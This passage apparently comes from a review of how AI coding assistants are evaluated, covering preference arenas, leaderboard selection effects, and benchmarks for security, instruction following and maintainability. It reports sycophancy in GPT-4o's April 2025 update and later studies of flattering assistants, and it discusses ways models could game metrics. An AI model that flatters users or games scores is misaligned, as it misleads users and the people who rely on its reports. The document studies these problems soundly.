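*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 developers at a technology company. Of these, 88% felt more productive with an assistant, although many kept only 25% to 50% of the code it generated. Like the early Copilot data, this suggests that people can benefit from code they don't keep, perhaps because it shows them an approach or introduces them to an unfamiliar library. The survey is small, and the researchers work for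 IBM, which sells a coding assistant.

### Which outcomes researchers measure

These studies belong to a large literature that rarely uses the same measures. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on how AI assistants affect developers. They found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, but the typical paper that set out to study productivity used only five. Even the time to finish a task was reported in seconds, percentages, scale ratings or interview remarks, so combining two studies could often show only whether time went up or down.

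Wittig and colleagues divided the papers into 27 that explicitly studied productivity and 18 that studied related outcomes, identified with the SPACE framework. Time was by far the most common measure overall. The papers on productivity also relied heavily on what developers produced, such as lines of code, pull requests and code quality. They seldom measured satisfaction or psychological effects, and none measured well-being. Those outcomes appeared mostly in papers that didn't call their subject productivity, so a manager who searches for research on productivity is likely to miss them.

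The results also varied with how researchers obtained them. In the 27 productivity papers, 71% of the results based on people's perceptions were positive and 7% were negative, compared with 55% and 14% of those based on objective measures. Wittig and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, because many results came from the same few papers and the two kinds of measure often covered different outcomes. But the difference is what one would expect if people commonly overestimate the help they get, as METR's developers did.

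The wording of surveys may contribute to this. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool made no difference or that it made things worse. If researchers count all disagreement as neutral, they can't detect harm. A scale from "much slower" to "much faster" would separate the two meanings, but it wouldn't correct errors in people's estimates.

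Developers were more critical when researchers asked about the assistant itself. Five of the eight results in this category were negative, mostly complaints about invented or incorrect code, even though the same research reported mainly positive effects on time. These findings are compatible, because an assistant that often makes mistakes can still save time if its users catch them quickly.

The review excluded studies that only compared models with one another, so it can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores help people more. It also found little evidence on effects that develop slowly, since 34 of the 45 papers collected their data on a single occasion and only six followed developers over a long period. A survey about the past week can't detect the problem the bank's interviewees worried about, which is that junior colleagues who accept working code will never learn to trace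 a fault through it.

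## Votes between answers: user preference as a measure

The obvious way to find out which of two assistants a person prefers is to show them two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Merge records and usage logs don't capture this preference. A preference vote needs no tests or reference solution, so it works for a condolence letter as well as for a sorting function. The best-known site for these votes is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is also known as LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks a winner, declares a tie or judges both answers bad. The site then reveals the models' names.

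### From votes to ratings

Counting wins isn't enough, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Leaderboards usually convert them to the scale of the Elo system, familiar from chess. On this scale, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. If R is a model's rating, the formula becomes

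probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 1300 and B 1200, A should win 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or about 64%, of their decisive votes. A lead of 20 points gives A only 53%, so users may find it nearly impossible to distinguish models several places apart on a leaderboard.

The method can also compare two models that voters have never seen side by side. If voters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, it predicts that they will prefer A to C by 6 to 1. This works only if preferences are consistent, and they may not be if people like A for its brevity and C for its warmth.

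Ratings are relative, so they would stay the same if every model improved by the same amount. They also don't show whether the winning answer was any good. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves out the votes in which users judged both answers bad. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller arena that ran for four days at a conference and online, such votes made up 129 of the 1,291 that counted.

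That arena had collected 1,685 votes. Its organisers threw out nearly a quarter, mostly votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. Voting on the main Arena site is voluntary, and *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that its data therefore reflect people's decisions to visit and vote. The public data don't identify voters either, so one person may account for many votes.

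### Voting inside the code editor

People who test a chatbot on a website may not ask for what they need at work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead collected votes inside Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. Its free extension shows two suggested completions, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignores both and keeps typing. Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for the model that generated it.

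In three months, the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. Chi and colleagues compared their ranking of the models with five others. The rank correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding leaderboard and 0.48 with its general one. The correlations were 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15 with LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, three coding benchmarks that don't involve users.

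The evidence in these figures that test results miss what programmers want is weaker than it looks, because each comparison involved at most ten models. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and all five correlations are below that.

The models' strengths were also close together, ranging from −0.15 to 0.07, so the formula predicts that the best model would beat the worst in only about 55% of votes. One reason may be that users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues randomised the order, so the top position favoured no model, but votes based on position can hide real differences. Suppose 72% of votes go to the top suggestion by habit and the rest reflect a considered choice. A model that wins 60% of the considered choices would then win only about 53% overall. Chi and colleagues doubt that users pressed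 Tab automatically, because users took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion. That is enough time to read one short suggestion, but perhaps not to compare two.

The tasks also differed. Only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena was algorithm design, which many coding benchmarks focus on, and models' win rates changed much more between algorithm design and website work than between Python and other languages. The correlations may therefore be low because the benchmarks tested the wrong tasks, rather than because passing tests is a poor measure of success on the right ones.

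Users also accept a suggestion before they find out whether it works. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *BigCodeArena* by running both programs for the voter. In their example, two models write the code for a photo gallery. Both versions look reasonable as text, but only one produces an attractive, working page when run. Voters can click through the results and edit the code before deciding.

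*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that near-ties, where voters barely favour either model, were much more common in BigCodeArena (41%) than in Chatbot Arena (17.6%). Close contests need many votes to settle. Distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split takes roughly 400 decisive votes between the two models, and distinguishing 52% takes about 2,400. BigCodeArena had 4,731 votes in total across its ten models.

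### Long answers and neat formatting

Votes can also reward things that have little to do with the quality of an answer. In August 2024, Arena's operators asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that voters liked long answers with headings, bold text and bulleted lists. They added these features to the rating formula, a method they call style control:

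probability that the left answer wins = σ(β_left − β_right + γ × style difference)

Here σ is the function that turns a difference in strength into a probability, and γ measures how much a style feature sways voters. For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers divided by their total length. If the left answer has 600 tokens and the right one 200, the difference is 400/800, or 0.5. With a γ of 0.8, chosen for illustration, voters would pick the longer answer 60% of the time even if the two models were equally strong. Without the extra term, the left model would appear to lead by about 70 points.

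Length had by far the largest effect of the features tested. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Programmers in Copilot Arena also favoured longer completions, but correcting for length and speed hardly changed the ranking there.

Style control can overcorrect. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and the formula would then subtract something that voters were right to value. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their observational analysis can't distinguish this from a preference for length itself. They propose randomised trials in which researchers would vary the length of answers.

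The correction also covers only the features that someone thought to measure, so a company whose model loses points for long answers can still try to win votes with a charming tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive.

Asking voters for their reasons might help, and *DSArena* (2026), an arena for data-analysis reports, records reasons with each vote. But people may not know what sways them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. Participants' stated priorities predicted little about which measurable features they rewarded in their ratings, and the reasons they gave reflected their impressions of an answer more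 than its measurable features.

### Entering many models and publishing one

An arena is harder to cheat than a fixed test in one respect, because visitors keep asking new questions, but companies can still choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million votes and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete in the arena with those of the companies they criticise.

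This is the regressional effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. If all 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated version will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues showed the role of luck by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

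Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the method was working as it should. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. The paper reports this result inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point gain would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

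Arena appears to be right about how much luck affects scores, and new votes do remove that effect. It promised that if more than ten versions had been tested in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. However, dropping several places by chance can still hurt a company whose margin of error overlaps with its rivals', because customers mostly see the rank.

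Fresh votes also can't help if the 27 versions really differ, because the company picks the version that is best at winning votes and new voters will keep preferring it. Arena sees this as a benefit, since the leaderboard has helped a company find its best model. That is true only to the extent that voters prefer the more useful model.

Access to Arena's data may widen the difference. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This looks like a Goodhart effect, but Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests, with answers judged by an AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the same training would impress human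 voters.

### When approval became a reward

A much more public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

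OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. A ChatGPT update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had reason to trust these ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an assistant that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, along with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

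Before the launch, the offline tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small share of users that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the formal pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impression against the good results. It relied on the results and finished releasing the update on 25 April. It changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

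The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same signal as the training. If a model learns to win approval, a test that counts approval will show an improvement. The experts judged the model independently, although their list of things to look for didn't explicitly include sycophancy.

The episode is probably a Goodhart effect on user approval, in which thumbs ratings were a useful sign of quality until OpenAI trained the model to raise them. But the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no figures that separate the causes. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

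OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over poor behaviour even when user trials look good. This policy gives more weight to its testers' judgement, which outsiders cannot check.

### Approval now and benefit later

A user may not know whether an answer helped until days after voting. Several studies from 2026 have looked for cases where early approval and later benefit differ.

The strongest evidence concerns personal advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to three unlabelled assistants. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the one that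 challenged them were more likely to praise its objectivity.

In a separate three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none. Users of the sycophantic assistant consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral assistant did, but they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contacts (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, and they spent no less time with other people. Because assignment was random, though, the result is good evidence that an assistant can get higher ratings in every session and still leave people slightly worse off in a way the ratings don't measure.

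Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a related pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. When there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message the AI had written, approval was well below average, often because the user already regretted it. But approval was above average when a user had apparently adopted a false belief.

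So people seem to mark an answer down for harm they have noticed, but someone who has come to believe something false hasn't noticed any. We can't tell from the study how the same users would have rated a better answer. It also found that one of the reward models Anthropic trains on preferences did little to encourage or discourage such responses. Training on preferences doesn't have to lead to the same result as it did with GPT-4o, especially if other goals shape the reward model.

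In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to ask people to rate a conversation straight after it ended and again when a later email suggested that they had acted on it, on average 44 hours afterwards. Trust changed in 40 of 71 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed, so a vote cast straight after the chat would have gone to the wrong answer.

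However, the study had only eight participants, and most of the chats it captured were about homework. The fall in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and it was the only significant result among the five qualities reported. Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by luck about 23% of the time. The method is more valuable than the finding, because a larger study could use it to check whether votes predict success.

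Users' votes also depend on how the question is worded. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users favoured a model's original answers over those of a retrained version when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

None of this evidence comes from professional programmers, and it is easier to prove that code has a bug than that advice about a marriage is bad. But RealHumanEval also found that people can work faster with a model they rate as less helpful.

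### Where a vote is the right measure

Votes work best when the reader's reaction is the goal, or close to it. If someone wants a friendlier tone in a letter or a better-looking web page, there is no fact for a test to check, and the person who asked is the best judge. That person is also the best judge of which of two correct explanations is clearer.

Votes are a poor measure when the important differences show up later or need expertise to see. Most programmers would choose the five-line version of the digit counter over the sixty-line one. But the median vote in Copilot Arena took seven seconds, and few people would notice in that time that the shorter version miscounts the digits in −12.

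For many tasks, a vote would be more informative if people cast it after using the answer. That is harder to arrange, because few people will run two versions of the same program for a month to compare them. A company could instead give each version of its model to a random group of users and ask them weeks later whether its answers had worked in practice. It would get far fewer responses than from a thumbs-up button, and would have to wait for them before releasing the next model.

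## Scoring instructions, style, security and upkeep alongside correctness

People usually vote before they know whether code is secure or easy to change, and each new model needs fresh votes. Some researchers have therefore tried to score these qualities automatically, so that the scores can appear beside the pass rate. They name a quality, write a rule that a program can check or a rubric (a list of criteria) that a judge can apply, and add it to a set of coding tasks. The last step, which many benchmarks omit, is to compare the new scores with people's judgements.

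A team that wants to penalise the nested conditions in the sixty-line digit counter could allow each function at most four branches, which are points where the code chooses between paths. The sixty-line version would fail and the five-line version would pass. But the rule doesn't cover the names a1 to a9, and an assistant could satisfy it by scattering the same conditions over twenty small functions. The team would have to ask programmers whether code that passes is easier to read.

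NoFunEval, an early benchmark of this kind, appeared in 2024 and covered running speed, maintainability and security. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that it compared the text of answers with a reference solution for similarity, which they consider unreliable. They wanted rules that a program could check exactly.

### Thirty rules a program can check

SWE-IF, first released in 2025 as Vibe Checker, measures instruction following (whether code obeys the user's stated constraints) separately from whether the code works. The researchers started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a linter (a program that checks Python code for poor style and likely mistakes without running it). They dropped narrow and overlapping rules, and any rule that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed over 90% of the time with no loss of correctness. They then added a few of their own, for a total of 30 rules,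 27 of which Ruff checks. One rule limits lines to 79 characters, another requires a particular documentation format, and another requires pathlib, a newer Python library for handling files.

Claude 4 Opus then picked five relevant and compatible rules for each task in two existing benchmarks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that resemble everyday programming, and LiveCodeBench has 1,055 contest problems. The researchers tested 31 models in two ways. In one, the model received the task and all its rules together. In the other, it wrote the program first, then received the rules one at a time and revised its code after each. The benchmarks' unit tests and the rule checkers graded the code.

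On the BigCodeBench tasks, adding five rules cut pass@1 by an average of 5.76% in a single turn and 9.31% over several turns. These are relative drops, so a model that had solved 50% of the tasks would solve about 47.1% in a single turn or 45.3% over several. The effect varied widely by model. In a single turn, o4 mini's score fell by 9.56%, while Claude 4 Opus's rose by 2.08%.

None of the rules changes what the code should do, so the drop suggests that models make more mistakes when they must meet more requirements. But the method probably exaggerates the drop, because the researchers filtered out easy rules that did no harm to correctness. The pathlib rule can also make correct code fail, because some tests replace Python's usual file-opening function with a mock, and code that uses pathlib bypasses the mock and crashes. Rules about libraries made up 2.2% of those added to BigCodeBench,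 so with five rules per task, this problem could affect at most about one task in nine.

Even the best models struggled to follow several rules at once. Claude 4 Opus obeyed a single added rule on 88.77% of the BigCodeBench tasks, but obeyed all five on only 46.75%. Its success rate on individual rules hardly changed, at 85.6%. The small failure rates added up, since five independent chances of 85.6% give 0.856⁵, or about 46%. A user with five such preferences would have to correct something in more than half of its answers.

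### Combining the two scores

Zhong and colleagues combined instruction following (IF) and functional correctness (Func) in a weighted average:

composite = a × IF + (1 − a) × Func

Func is pass@1 on the original tasks, and IF is the share of tasks on which the model follows one added rule in a single turn. The weight a ranges from 0 (only correctness counts) to 1 (only instruction following counts), and changing it can change which of two models scores higher.

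| Weight a | o4 mini | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.28 | 51.05 |
| 0.24 | 60.09 | 60.10 |
| 0.4 | 65.30 | 66.14 |
| 1 | 84.82 | 88.77 |

With a = 0, o4 mini leads by 1.23 points. Claude 4 Opus leads by 3.95 points on instruction following, so the two tie when 1.23(1 − a) = 3.95a, or a ≈ 0.24.

The researchers looked for the weight that made the composite agree best with LMArena's coding ratings, which come from more than 800,000 votes. On the BigCodeBench tasks, the Pearson correlation was highest at a = 0.4. Voters preferred Claude 4 Opus (rated 1481) to o4 mini (1428), and the composite, unlike pass@1, ranks the two models in that order.

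### How much the 40% means

Thirty of the 31 models had an LMArena rating. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation with these ratings is about 0.66 for correctness alone, 0.70 for instruction following alone and 0.75 for the best mix of the two. Some of the mix's advantage is automatic, because the search includes a = 0 and a = 1, so the best mix can't do worse than either part on the data used to fit it. A fairer test would fit the weight on some models and check it on others, but Zhong and colleagues don't report one.

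The data also constrain the weight only loosely. Any a from 0.2 to 0.7 gives a correlation between 0.73 and 0.75, and the researchers' best value rises to 0.7 when they compare rankings instead of scores. Two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 3 12B, also strongly influence the results. Without them, the best a is about 0.5 and the mix does barely better than instruction following alone (0.65 against 0.63), while correctness alone falls to 0.46. Removing them therefore weakens the case for any particular weight more than the case for measuring instruction following.

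A weight of 40% also doesn't mean that instruction following makes up 40% of what users want. The models' instruction-following scores vary about twice as much as their pass rates, with standard deviations of 6.7 and 3.2 points, so instruction following separates the models more than correctness does in the 40/60 mix.

On the LiveCodeBench tasks, correctness alone tracked the LMArena ratings better than instruction following alone, the reverse of the BigCodeBench result. A likely reason is that pass rates varied more between models on LiveCodeBench (22% to 85%) than on BigCodeBench (38% to 53%). Zhong and colleagues conclude instead that users care more about instructions in everyday programming and more about correctness in contests. But both comparisons used the same ratings, so voters' preferences can't explain the difference.

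The voters hadn't given these instructions either. The researchers chose the rules partly because a linter could check them, and probably few visitors to LMArena had asked for pathlib. A model that follows Ruff's rules may also be better at following visitors' own instructions, or it may be a newer and better model overall. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking users to state their own constraints, then checking whether they vote for the answer that meets them.

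### Security

A linter misses many security flaws because they depend on what an attacker can make the running program do. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, test for these flaws by attacking the program. They took 150 vulnerabilities from real projects, removed the code around each one, and had agents write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, with the agent rewriting a function, a file or a larger part of the project.

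Wu and colleagues checked their tests unusually carefully, requiring the original vulnerable code to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code to pass both. Many tests in an earlier collection only searched the text of the code, so a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comment. The researchers replaced these tests, then confirmed that vulnerable code still failed when they pasted the fix into it as a comment.

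Six recent models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that also resisted the attack for only 16.4% to 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures were 89.1% and 24.7%, so about 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote an import service that passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. The service read uploaded files with a parser that executes instructions hidden in them. Two other models used the safe version of the same parser.

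These rates don't apply to ordinary programming. Every task comes from code where human programmers had left a vulnerability, so their original code would score zero. The selection also favoured hard cases. Some models reproduced the original code from memory, including the flaw. Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the benchmark and used its own model to help write the tests, though that model ranked in the middle.

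Part of the gap arises because the request doesn't mention security. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working, secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2% and lowered its functional pass rate by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained 15.6 and 16.9 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1.1. Even with the reminder, models almost never withheld data that a response shouldn't reveal, perhaps because that requires thinking about who will use the program.

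An earlier benchmark found a sharper conflict between the two goals. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 186 feature requests from Python projects. The best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 57% of them, but only 11.8% securely. Its instructions already included a general reminder about security. When it also had to list likely risks before starting, the share solved securely rose to 14.5%, but the 57% fell to 50%.

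### Upkeep and efficiency

The way to find out whether code is easy to change is to change it, so *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own earlier work. It contains 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python files, then has to add other programming languages, pattern matching and automatic fixes. If it designed the first version only for Python, it has to rewrite much of it.

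Hidden tests check each stage, and two further measures cover the state of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate others or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated:

mass of a function = complexity × √(number of lines)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

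Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 19 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 19 × 10 = 190 and the small ones have 3 × 4 = 12 each, so erosion is 190/310, or about 0.61.

GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and in one program the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-written projects, although it also rose over time in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is rough because the human projects were different programs. It also can't show that programmers find low-erosion code easier to work with, which would require asking or timing them.

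Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly counted code that works but is poorly structured in *Needle in the Repo*. They gave 23 model set-ups 21 small C++ tasks, each with hidden checks on how the change fits the project. Of the 483 attempts, 64 (13.3%) passed all the functional tests but failed a structural check, or about 27% of the attempts that worked.

Some of these checks are debatable. In one task, 17 of the 23 set-ups failed because they wrote a separate addition function for each type of number instead of one general function for all of them, though some programmers might prefer four plain lines. Another check treats the name of a standard number-reading function as a sign of duplicated work, so a sound solution that uses the function could fail, much as correct fixes can fail over-strict unit tests. Zhu and colleagues say they treat such matches only as signals within a project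 they designed around them.

Efficiency has received less attention. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared an older and a newer model from each of two companies on 300 SWE-bench tasks. The newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, each solved 133, while the older ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, solved 108 and 79. On tasks that both models in a pair solved, the newer model's code scored no better on two automatic quality checkers. Differences in processor time were small and inconsistent, and the newer models' code used slightly more memory. The researchers measured speed and memory while running the projects' ordinary tests, which may not reveal code that slows down badly on large amounts of data.

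### Rubrics and model judges

Researchers often have a language model apply a rubric to score qualities that no fixed rule captures, such as sensible design. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes one method, in which an agent explores the project and writes a checklist of weighted yes-or-no criteria for the task. A judge model then marks each proposed change against the checklist without running the code.

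A rubric for the digit counter might give two points for handling negative numbers, one for clear names and one for avoiding repeated conditions. The sixty-line version would get two points for correctness and the five-line version two for clarity, so they would tie, and changing any one weight would break the tie. Researchers who write a rubric face the same choice as those who set the weight a in the composite, but the choice is harder to see when it is spread over thirty criteria.

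Model judges can agree with experts on single criteria about as often as experts agree with each other. *sudo L7* (2026) reports that each model grader matched a software engineer on 85% to 86% of criteria, and a second engineer matched the first on 85%. However, where the models were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, which probably raised all these figures. When the task was to choose the better of two attempts, Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, but GPT-6 Astra agreed on only 9, although the two models had done about equally well on single criteria. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but a judge can evidently be right on most criteria and still choose the worse attempt.

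Much of the agreement between model judges and people can come from the rubric itself. In *PrismaCoder* (2026), three model judges and twenty people scored 100 pieces of code, first with a single overall score and then with a rubric. Agreement between judges and people, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.30–0.51 to 0.86–0.92. With a shared checklist, everyone judges the same things, so the scores become more reliable. But if the checklist omits something users care about, neither the people nor the models will score it.

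Consistency is even weaker evidence. The judge in *SWE Atlas* (2026) gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of items, but a judge that always favoured long answers would be just as consistent. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that, on six of 11 themes that match established criteria for good code, at least one model judge's preferences diverged from developers'. A rubric that works for people may also fail when a model applies it. *Trace2Eval* (2026) revised its rubric until human raters largely agreed, then found that a model using the same rubric didn't match them closely enough, and had to recalibrate it.

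### Whether more measures mean more targets

A pass rate gives developers no reason to train a model to write secure code, so adding a good security test removes one way to score well while serving users badly. In Karwowski and colleagues' geometric picture, the test brings the proxy's direction closer to that of the true goal, so real value is less likely to fall later as developers optimise for the proxy.

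But each new measure can also be exploited. In the erosion example, splitting the large function into two, each with a complexity of 10, would reduce erosion from 0.61 to zero, because only functions above 10 count. The program's conditions would be just as tangled, but spread across two functions. Running an automatic formatter on the model's output can shorten most long lines, which raises the model's instruction-following score but barely benefits the user.

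A weighted average also lets an easy gain on one measure make up for a serious loss on another. With a = 0.4, 15 extra points of instruction following count as much as 10 extra points of correctness, and a company will probably pursue whichever is easier. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* avoids this trade by counting a solution only if it both works and resists the attack. That suits security, where a failure can be disqualifying. The same rule would be too harsh for line length, since few users would reject working code over an 80-character line.

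Developers can already train on these measures. Zhong and colleagues offer their rule checkers as a source of rewards, and *AuraForge* (2026) describes how to generate security tests for training coding agents. One of its agents researches a known vulnerability and another writes tests for it. The first agent doesn't list possible defences, because naming one would steer the tests towards it and could penalise other sound solutions. Models trained this way may well write safer code, but their scores on similar tests would be weak evidence of that.

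Asking a model to improve on one measure can make it worse on another. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of wasteful habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models they tested this way, that share fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and the code usually still got worse from stage to stage. The researchers saw the trade-off because they measured both erosion and correctness, and they would have missed a similar loss in anything they didn't measure.

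Comparisons between generations of models don't yet show that training for correctness has damaged other qualities. Sun and colleagues found neither a consistent improvement nor a clear decline. Zhao and colleagues report one result that could fit a Goodhart effect. On tasks that all four of their models solved, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% for the newer and generally more capable Gemini 3 Pro. But the shared set was small, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks with any one agent framework. Gemini 3 Pro also did better with one of the three frameworks.

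A company could run a stronger test by training a model on twenty of SWE-IF's thirty rules and holding back the other ten. If the model improved only on the twenty, it would have learned those rules but little about following instructions in general. If it improved on all thirty, programmers would still have to rate the code, because a model can learn to satisfy a linter without writing code that colleagues would prefer to maintain.

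## Tests that include a user, simulated or real

Like the unit tests they supplement, most scores for style, security and maintainability grade only one answer to one request, with no reply from a user. One version of SWE-IF adds rules over several turns, but it adds the same rules whatever the model has written.

Real requests are often less complete than benchmark prompts. A programmer who wants a digit counter may type only "count the even and odd digits". A good assistant might ask whether the number can be negative. The programmer might complain that the answer is too long, rename a variable by hand while the assistant is still working, or decide after seeing the result that zeros need their own count. A fixed prompt with one graded answer can't show how an assistant handles clarification, correction, interruption or a change of goal. An assistant that stops to ask a useful question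 has submitted no code and gets zero, so a company that trains for the benchmark has a reason to teach its model to guess.

### The parts of an interactive test

An interactive test starts from a hidden intent, which is everything the user wants, including what the opening request leaves out. For the digit counter, the user might want a short function that accepts negative numbers, with no changes to other files. A person or a language model instructed to act like one (a simulated user) then plays the user. The designers also need rules for what the user reveals and when. The user might mention negative numbers only if the assistant asks, and object to the length only after seeing a long program.

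Finally, the test needs separate scores for the outcome and the user's effort. Suppose one assistant asks about negative numbers and then writes the five-line version correctly. Another writes sixty lines, and the user has to send three corrections before the code is right. Both programs pass in the end, so only the effort score distinguishes the two assistants.

Lee and colleagues (2022) introduced HALIE, an early framework for this kind of testing, in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. They studied people using language models for conversation, question answering, crosswords, summaries and metaphors. The survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) describes three ways in which HALIE went beyond ordinary evaluation. Researchers recorded the process, such as users' edits, as well as the final text. They also asked users for their own judgement of the model and measured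 preferences such as enjoyment.

*SWE-Together* (2026) measures user effort with coding agents. It rebuilds tasks from recorded sessions and has a simulated user pursue the original user's goal, intervening only under conditions taken from the recording. A judge model checks the final code, and a separate measure, User Correction, tracks the corrective steering the agent needed. User Correction measures effort more directly than edit similarity does, but it omits the effort of reading. Long answers don't burden a simulated user as they do a real one, so a count of corrections will understate the effort they require.

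### What recorded sessions look like

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examines 4,782 agent sessions from users of code editors made by JetBrains, where all three researchers work. About half of the sessions contained a single user message, and the paper focuses on the 33% with at least three.

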